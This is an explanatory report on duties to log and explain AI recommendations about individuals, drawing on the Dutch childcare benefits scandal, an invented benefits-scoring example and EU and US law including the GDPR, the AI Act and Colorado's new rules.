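# Logging and explaining AI recommendations about individuals: duties, methods and limits

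## What it means to log recommendations about people and explain them

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems that recommend actions about particular people, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or investigating a claim. Logging those recommendations means recording the system's inputs and outputs and what people then did. Explaining them means telling someone with authority over the case why the system picked out that person. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a government agency did neither adequately, and official inquiries have documented the failure in unusual detail.

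The Dutch state pays parents who work or study an advance towards their childcare costs. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefits and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for a parent to be treated this way. The affair became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. From 2013 Toeslagen, the authority's benefits arm, used a "risk classification model" to choose some of the applications it checked. The model scored each application's risk of containing errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a civil servant reviewed the applications with the highest scores and could label them fraudulent, but received no information about why the system had scored them so high.

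The Dutch tax administration admitted in writing that the caseworker does not know why the system selects a case. Amnesty's source, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the statement. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, adds that caseworkers did not know the score either. Much of the information existed, but caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019 that list the model's indicators and the points for each. On the card for May 2018, the nationality field was worth 8 points or minus 1, depending on its value. Because caseworkers did not know why they had received a file, they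 could not tell the parent what looked wrong with it, and parents who asked often got no answer.

The model accounts for only part of the scandal. The benefits service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts nearly 93,000 childcare and housing benefit applications that the model selected, from more than 80,000 people. About 5,500 of those people were also recognised as victims. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The benefits service's study also found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's selections more harshly than files from other checks, though one of its two comparison groups proved unsuitable. Much of the damage came after selection, when officials applied the law so strictly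 that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. In December 2026, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about a court ruling that the State is liable for harm to a victim's children.

### Roles, recommendations and decisions

The *provider* builds an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it to make or support decisions. An *overseer* is a person with authority to question, change or stop a recommendation, such as a caseworker, an auditor or a regulator. The *affected person* is the individual the recommendation is about. Toeslagen's own staff developed the Dutch model, so provider and deployer were the same body. The arrangement is more complicated when a bank buys its scoring software, because the people who know how it produces scores work for a different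 company from the people who must answer for them, and the law gives the two companies different duties.

A *recommendation* is an output that proposes, ranks or scores an action about a particular person. A *consequential decision* has legal or similarly serious effects on that person, as when an agency ends a benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter dated 8 December, stresses that Toeslagen's model only ranked applications and that staff always decided on entitlement. But the recommendation alone held back money from parents before any official had opened the file. A new applicant whom the model selected waited for the first payment, sometimes for several months. An existing recipient kept the old amount but went without the increase they had requested.

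A recommendation can also become the decision in practice. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, describes automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a good automated system to defer to it until they overlook evidence that it is failing. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications that the Dutch model selected. That figure could result from an accurate model or from caseworkers assuming that a selected file must have something wrong with it, and strict rules would have raised it in either case. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need the caseworkers' own reasons for each file.

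### The case of Ms M

Take an invented benefits agency. Each month it scores 10,000 claimants and refers 200 of them for investigation, and one of the 200 is Ms M. Every claimant starts at 0.10. The model adds 0.20 for a late income report, 0.10 for a change of address, a further 0.30 if both apply, and 0.05 for living alone. The agency refers anyone who reaches 0.60. Ms M reported her income late, has moved and lives alone, so her score is

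0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.75

A real model may have dozens or thousands of such terms, and few overseers would see them. This model is small enough that a reader can check any explanation against its sum.

The agency also gives its caseworkers a language-model assistant that writes case summaries and answers questions. A summary contains no proposal, so it is not strictly a recommendation. But if it leaves out a phone call in which Ms M reported her new address, it can influence the decision as much as the score does, so the record has to cover the assistant's messages too.

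Both systems have real counterparts in Britain. Citing documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Computer Weekly reported that the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to score almost a million claims for benefit advances a year. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum cases and one that searches asylum policy.

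### Why neither model comes with a list of reasons

A trained scoring model is a formula whose numbers come from past cases. Staff collect old claims that someone has already checked, mark each as correct or incorrect, and choose facts that might tell the two groups apart. A training program, rather than anyone at the agency, then sets the number for each fact, such as 0.20 for a late report. It adjusts these numbers until the formula gives high scores to the incorrect claims and low scores to the correct ones.

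Toeslagen did this with thousands of applications that its staff had checked by hand. For each indicator, the program looked for a cut-off, such as 10 kilometres between home and nursery. Indicators that separated correct from incorrect applications more sharply contributed more to the score. Staff regularly added new examples, which changed the weights. In its December letter, the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the model captured correlation and that nobody had established causes beforehand.

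Training produces a set of numbers, each a summary of other people's files. The 0.20 means that claims with a late income report contained errors more often. It does not show why they did, or whether Ms M's claim contains an error. Combinations are harder to explain, because the extra 0.30 applies to the late report and the change of address together, and the formula does not determine how much of it to attribute to each.

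When the Dutch parliament asked how heavily each indicator had weighed, the state secretary replied that she could not give the effect of a single indicator on the score over time, because the indicators strengthened or weakened one another. For example, two people registered at an address might be a lone parent and a child, or two adults with no children, so the model linked the number of people registered there to the number of children. Her answer seems slightly at odds with the scorecards, which give points per indicator. Both are probably right, because a scorecard fixes the points for one version of the model, but those points depended on which other indicators were in it and changed with retraining.

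A language model is a far larger formula, often with many billions of numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. To summarise Ms M's file, the program computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. No step produces a list of reasons for mentioning the late report and omitting the phone call. If a caseworker asks for reasons, the program generates a fluent reply by the same process, and such self-explanations are often unreliable. The assistant is also a separate program from the scoring model, so unless the agency gives it the scoring model's workings, its answer to a question about the 0.75 score can only be a plausible guess from the file.

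### Five questions inside "why this person?"

A log records what happened: the inputs, the score, the time, the model version and the caseworker's action. A *decision record* is the set of log entries from which someone can reconstruct one recommendation and what people did with it. An explanation is an account of why the system produced that output. An overseer who asks "why Ms M?" may want the record, an explanation, or something that neither provides.

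| What the overseer wants to know | Where the answer comes from | For Ms M |
|---|---|---|
| Which data about her did the system use? | The log | Late income report, change of address, living alone |
| What moved her score? | An explanation technique, applied to the logged inputs and the model | How 0.10 became 0.75 |
| Why her and not someone else? | The log, for the selection rule and other people's scores; an explanation technique, for the differences that mattered | 0.75 against a threshold of 0.60 |
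| Are those good reasons? | A human justification | Whether a move and a late report warrant an investigation |
| Who decided? | The log, if it covers people as well as software | Whoever opened the investigation, and whoever set the threshold |

The Dutch compensation scheme shows how important a simple record of events can be. The government counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter, because they had no chance to respond. NL Times, summarising an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims, that many had received letters, and that successive state secretaries had blocked the use of the letter records. Many in government had assumed that the records were incomplete, but government auditors concluded in 2026 that their accuracy was beyond doubt. The 20,000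 figure is based on seven sources and internal documents, and the ministry replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. A log can still establish whether a letter was sent to a particular parent, if officials are willing to consult it.

Finding out what moved a score requires a log, though the log alone is not enough. The tax administration said that nationality had been a factor in Toeslagen's model since 2013, but the data protection authority could not verify this for the period before March 2016 because Toeslagen had not documented the model's training before then. Toeslagen's 2024 study did not assess whether the model had selected people correctly, and cited an earlier analysis of why a reconstruction was impossible.

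The facts that raised a person's score do not necessarily explain why the system chose that person over another. Living alone raised Ms M's score by 0.05 but made no difference to her referral, since she would have reached 0.70 without it. Under the agency's formula, only claimants who both reported late and moved can reach 0.60, so all 200 people referred that month had done both.

It would have been harder to tell a Dutch parent why their application was selected. The average score was 0.05 and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, but the number that Toeslagen selected depended on how many staff were free. It also excluded applications that had no changes, were under objection or had recently been checked. The state secretary therefore told parliament that an individual score was little indication of the chance of selection. To explain a selection, an overseer would have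 needed the other scores from that month, the number of staff available and the list of exclusions.

No technique can establish whether the reasons for a recommendation are good. Toeslagen included Dutch citizenship as an indicator partly because an organised group had recently committed fraud using people from Bulgaria, and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The indicator did help to predict errors for some years, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Telling a parent "your score is higher because you are not Dutch" would have described the model accurately, but it would also have been an admission of wrongdoing. Ms M's agency also has to defend its indicators. Someone who has just left a violent partner may well have moved, missed a reporting date and begun living alone, and people at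 the agency have to argue that investigating her is fair.

The last question is who decided. The answer includes the caseworker who acted on the referral, the manager who set the threshold and the staff who chose the indicators. A log that records only the caseworker's action leaves the others out. It also matters what the caseworker knew when acting, and Toeslagen changed its approach to this. In September 2021 it decided to pilot a replacement system on 500 housing benefit applications, using fixed indicators instead of shifting weights. In the design described in the Ministerie van Financiën letter of November, the caseworker knows why the system selected the application and tells the claimant.

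## Finding the duties that European law imposes

Toeslagen chose to tell the claimants in its pilot why the system had selected them. Two European Union laws require parts of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties, including logging, oversight and explanation, according to how much risk an AI system poses. Most of its duties for systems like the one that scored Ms M begin in December 2027 at the earliest. For now, people who want an explanation must rely mainly on the GDPR.

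### Which uses count as high-risk

A deployer first has to find out whether its system is "high-risk". For recommendations about people, this depends mostly on the list of uses in Annex III of the AI Act. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) go through the list in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry. The list includes filtering job applicants, admitting and marking students, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and certain uses in policing, asylum and the courts. It also covers systems that authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

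The model at Ms M's agency appears to do some of this, although the agency could argue that the model only ranks claimants for investigation and a caseworker then judges entitlement. The purpose of the score is to find benefits to reduce or reclaim, and the list exempts fraud detection only in its entry on credit scoring. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification and took comments on them until 23 June 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The final version was still due when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, updated its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) in July.

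A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, warns that operators may use this exemption for systems that belong in the high-risk category. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them, as the agency's scoring model does.

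The language-model assistant is a harder case, since its provider could claim an exemption by calling a case summary preparatory. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that if the exemption is valid, it also removes the right to an explanation. But a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it used the output only as preparation.

### Logging, instructions and oversight

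Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log should help to identify situations in which the system may become risky or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 12*).

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has detailed minimum logging requirements. Its log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

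There is no such list for benefits, and Article 12 does not require a log of every message or score. If the agency logged only the model version, the number of claims scored each month and any errors, the log would arguably serve all three purposes, but nobody could reconstruct Ms M's 0.75 from it. Monitoring for discrimination is probably impossible without individual cases, but the Act leaves that judgement largely to the provider. Technical standards for logging may eventually narrow the provider's choice.

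Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer, but not the affected person. The deployer must be able to interpret the output, and the provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Toeslagen caseworkers could not have overseen the model in this way, because they saw neither the score nor the indicators behind it.

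Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The Dutch benefits scandal became public about five years after the model came into use, and most of the parents' logs would have been gone by then if they had been kept only for the minimum period. An agency has good reason to keep its logs for longer if claimants can challenge a repayment demand years later.

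Article 26 also requires the deployer to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists with the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that many people would otherwise never learn that there was anything to ask about.

### Whether the right to an explanation applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act lets an affected person demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right arises when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not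 apply where other EU law already provides it.

All these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Those sections include Articles 6, 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amended it nor changed its date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) says that obligations the Omnibus did not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

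It is much less clear whom the Article 86 right binds. The right requires a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which gives Annex III systems that status, does not apply until December 2027. A deployer can therefore argue that no such system exists in law yet. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already describes the systems, and that legislators could have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

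Article 111(2) creates a more serious difficulty. For high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III duties begin, "this Regulation" applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. The bans on prohibited practices apply regardless. Every system in use today predates December 2027, so a literal reading would suspend Article 86 for all of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the postponed high-risk requirements. The Omnibus's recital supports the narrower reading because it discusses the exemption mainly in terms of product design and certification, but the operative wording favours deployers.

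The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. It could end sooner if the agency changed its model significantly after December 2027, but it is unclear whether regular retraining, such as Toeslagen's, would count as a significant change. Until a court rules on these points, someone in Ms M's position can cite Article 86 but should not depend on it.

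The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) received its first questions about Article 86 before the article applied. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case, Yettel Bulgaria, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the article covered the company's automatic calculation of fees. A second Bulgarian reference, listed by EU Law Radar, concerns whether a deployer satisfies the Article 86 right if an expert has used professional skill and experience to check the result. Annex III does not mention phone bills, so these cases may do little to clarify the position of benefit claimants.

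### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 gives everyone access to their own data. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them.

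Until the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the word "solely" seemed to leave out most of the systems that matter here, because organisations usually have a person take the final step. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, called the factors and weights a trade secret, and argued that the decision was the lender's.

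The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depended decisively on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA, which calculated it, could have said that it had made no decision.

For Ms M, the ruling makes the caseworkers' habits legally important. If they nearly always cut the benefit of anyone the model refers, without recording reasons of their own, the score arguably determines the outcome and the GDPR right applies. If they often clear people after a real investigation, the right probably does not apply. AlgoSoc treats fraud detection followed by human investigation as a typical case outside Article 22. To decide whether the right applies, a court would need the reasons recorded in each file, which an auditor also needs to detect automation bias.

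Ms M could also argue that the referral is itself a decision, since the agency refers anyone whose score reaches 0.60 without human intervention. She would then have to show that the referral significantly affects her, which would be easier if the agency froze her payments in the meantime, as Toeslagen did with some new applicants. How significant the effect must be is still in dispute. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), the CJEU is to decide in an Austrian case whether an online shop takes an automated decision when it refuses "buy now, pay later" because of a credit rating.

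### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

The fullest account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. She complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had given her neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor an adequate reason why it could not.

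She had won, but the court responsible for enforcing the judgment did not know what the company had to hand over. It asked the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and its purpose is to let her challenge the decision. If she received only a credit formula, she would still have to work out which of its terms had counted against her.

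The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For Ms M, the agency could write that her score would have been 0.25 if she had reported her income on time, or 0.35 if she had not moved, and that both are below the 0.60 threshold for referral. She could understand that without seeing the formula. If her report had in fact arrived on time, she would also know which entry to dispute. Finding such changes takes more work in a larger model.

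Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A deployer that buys a scoring system should make sure its contract lets it obtain information from the provider about how the system works, since the provider's refusal to disclose this is no longer a sufficient answer.

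The words "actually applied" bring the GDPR close to requiring a *faithful* explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the output. But the CJEU did not say how to test whether a description is true, and most affected people cannot check.

### What Article 86 adds, and what it leaves out

AlgoSoc argued in April 2024, before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, that Article 86 added little to the GDPR. SCHUFA had already extended Article 22 to some decisions in which a person takes part, and Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree that SCHUFA removed much of the need for a separate right, but they argue that one cannot assume the legislators passed a rule with no effect, so Article 86 must reach somewhat further than the GDPR. On their reading, it covers any use of an output that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the decision.

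The difference matters most for cases like Ms M's, where a model selects a case and a person then investigates it. AlgoSoc names benefits as an area where Article 86 could fill a gap. A recital in the Act makes this less clear because it refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, which would exclude some cases in which the caseworker did substantial work.

Even where Article 86 applies, it requires less than it may seem to. An agency could probably satisfy the wording by calling the score one factor among several and listing the late income report and the change of address. The article does not oblige the agency to test whether the "main elements" it names are the ones that changed the score. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the same Austrian ministry, that the article does not explain how much detail is enough.

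Enforcement is uncertain too. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the Act does not list Article 86 among the provisions that carry this fine, so any penalty for breaching Article 86 depends largely on national law.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents consumer groups from more than 30 countries, wants official guidelines to close some of these gaps. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should carry over to Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful". BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. It also wants explanations to give people enough information to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national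 regulator that enforces the Act. For example, an explanation should let someone recognise that there was no effective human oversight. BEUC accepts that these proposals may eventually need legislation. They concentrate on what the person receives and do not include a technical test of whether the explanation is true.

Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also ask the market surveillance authority for documentation kept under the Act, and the authority can demand it from the deployer. These bodies may have little to request until the logging and documentation duties begin.

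### Britain, and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 with rules that generally permit such decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that takes a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" must give the person information about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This is useful to ask about when an agency's caseworkers rarely disagree with the score. British courts may take account of SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet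 but do not have to follow them.

The EU may loosen its rules as well. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus was one part of a larger package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part would amend the GDPR. As proposed, it would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. It would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, which could affect a claimant who wants her file to fight a benefit decision. These changes are not law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the security consultancy usd expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

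### What the agency owes Ms M

We assume that the agency is in an EU country and that its scoring model was already in service in December 2026. The AI Act dates below could be earlier if the agency significantly changes the model after December 2027.

| What the agency owes | Legal basis | When |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her personal data, including the inputs and the score, normally within a month of her request | GDPR Article 15 | Now |
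| An intelligible account of how it used her data to reach 0.75 | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Now, if the score largely determines a decision with serious effects |
| A law that authorises the automated decision, with suitable safeguards | GDPR Article 22 | Now, on the same condition |
| An explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act Article 86 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but open to challenge; by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
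| Notice that it uses a high-risk system on her | AI Act Article 26 | By 2 August 2030 |
| A competent overseer with authority to disregard the score | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Logs kept for at least six months, though she has no direct right under the AI Act to see them | AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26 | By 2 August 2030 |

If the agency cuts her benefit, national administrative law will usually require it to give reasons for that as well.

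European law only partly covers the assistant's summary, which left out her phone call about the new address. The summary is personal data, so she can ask for a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR, compare it with her file and notice the omission. But she can do this only if the agency kept the summary. If the assistant falls outside the high-risk category, the AI Act's logging rules will not require the agency to keep it, even after 2030.

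## Finding the duties that United States law imposes

No federal law gives Americans a general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Their rights depend on the kind of decision and on where they live. Lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require explanations for decisions on jobs, housing and public benefits as well.

### Principal reasons in lending

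The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress amended it to require creditors to give specific reasons when they take *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan. Legislators expected this to discourage discrimination and to show applicants what they could correct. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of adverse action must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

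Regulation B calls for the *principal reasons*, meaning the specific main grounds for the decision. A creditor may not simply cite its internal policy or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The creditor need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

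These rules suit a simple scorecard, where staff can see how many points an applicant lost on each factor. Working out the principal reasons from a complex model is much harder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a creditor may not use a complex model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the fact, only approximate the model, and that a creditor must be able to check their accuracy.

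Circular 2023-03 concerned the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. If a creditor's model rejected someone because of their profession, the creditor could not tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest option. If the model cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too general a reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B on discrimination and special lending programmes, but these would not change the notice rules. The withdrawal did remove the official statement that lenders must give specific reasons even when their models are complex. A court would now have to reach that conclusion from the statute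 and the regulation, which should not be difficult, since neither contains an exception for complex models.

ECOA does not help Ms M, because a benefit is not credit. The Constitution would give her some protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a chance to be heard before it ends their payments. The notice must cover the agency's reasons for stopping the benefit, but not necessarily why the model selected her.

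### What Colorado's law requires

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers consequential decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, which means the output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the 2024 law was somewhat broader because it also covered outputs that could alter the outcome, even if they did not.

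A deployer must give notice before it uses such a system, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to find out which system and which kinds of data it used, and how to exercise the rights to have inaccurate data corrected and to ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover the score itself. A lender can use its federal notice for this purpose if it adds the information that Colorado requires.

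Deployers must keep records for at least three years after the decision, six times the minimum in the EU's AI Act. The statute requires whatever records are "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and lists version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of measures to reduce risk as examples. None of these examples covers individual cases. But an agency could hardly prove that it had correctly described the role of Ms M's score without her inputs, the output and the caseworker's reasons, so the duty to explain implies a duty to log them.

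Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking action.

Ms M's agency could argue that the law does not apply to it. The law defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which is an odd description of a public body. However, the law does list public benefits, and Klamann reported in The Denver Post that it binds companies and agencies. The agency has a stronger argument in the definition of a consequential decision, which excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. It could argue that this exclusion covers the referral, but it would be harder to argue that the exclusion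 covers the later decision to stop her benefit. The law probably does not cover the language-model assistant, since it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review.

### Specific reasons in the August draft

The statute requires a description of the system's role but does not mention principal reasons. The attorney general's office added them in the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published on 11 August 2026. As in Regulation B, a reference to internal standards or policies is not enough. Stating "credit score and length of employment" is sufficient.

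The draft goes further than Regulation B on inferences and scores. If a principal reason was an inference about the person, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because of socioeconomic status, which the system inferred from employment history and location. If a principal reason was a score, the deployer must disclose the score. A landlord who doubles a deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage would have to tell the tenant that the score was 82 out of 100 and that it came from rental history and a credit score. The deployer must also disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal and any missing information that it would have needed.

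Two clauses of the draft deal with systems that nobody can explain. Under them, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the decision. This is close to the position the CFPB abandoned in 2025, but it covers a much wider range of decisions. Like the Dun & Bradstreet judgment in Europe, the draft requires accuracy without specifying a test for it.

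Deployers that buy their systems depend on the provider, which Colorado calls the developer. The draft calls for developers to include instructions, "as appropriate", for working out which factors produced a particular output. A developer may withhold trade secrets but must still give deployers what they need in another way.

A person who asks for their data would receive the inputs and the final score. Anyone who asks where the data came from would get the name of each source, including the data brokers in between. If the deployer got a fact from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word that it is wrong is enough.

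### When a score "materially influences" a decision

All these duties depend on whether the system materially influenced the decision. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two definitions of a negligible factor. Under the trivial-factor test, which is stricter for deployers, an output would be negligible only if its impact was trifling or incidental. Under the substantial-factor test, it would be negligible if other evidence played a significantly larger role. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

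Both versions presume influence if a score concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision agrees with it. The deployer can then produce evidence to the contrary. Under the trivial-factor test, the deployer could show that the decision-maker never saw the output. Toeslagen might have benefited from that, since its caseworkers did not know the scores, even though the model had selected the files for their review. Under the substantial-factor test, the question is instead whether someone with authority and expertise independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision.

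Business groups objected to the presumption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that agreement between an output and a decision does not show that one caused the other. That is correct, and Toeslagen's high rate of benefit cuts was ambiguous for the same reason. But Ms M cannot see how her caseworker reached the decision, and the agency can record it at the time, so it seems reasonable to make the agency produce the evidence.

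The department published an interim draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the Chamber's response and much of what the draft retained. The department chose the substantial-factor test, which the Chamber had preferred. It kept the presumption and the requirements to disclose final scores on request and name data sources. It added another presumption, that deployers know where their vendors' data comes from, and a 15-day deadline for listing other organisations that hold relevant data.

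It is less clear whether the clauses on systems that nobody can explain survived, so for now they are best treated as the August position. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page confirms that the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. No final rules had appeared by early December.

Under the substantial-factor test, the agency may not owe Ms M a notice about the score if her caseworker investigates properly and finds good evidence of an error, even though nobody would have opened her file without the score. The securities industry wants to make this explicit. SIFMA's *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* asks the department to recognise that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision.

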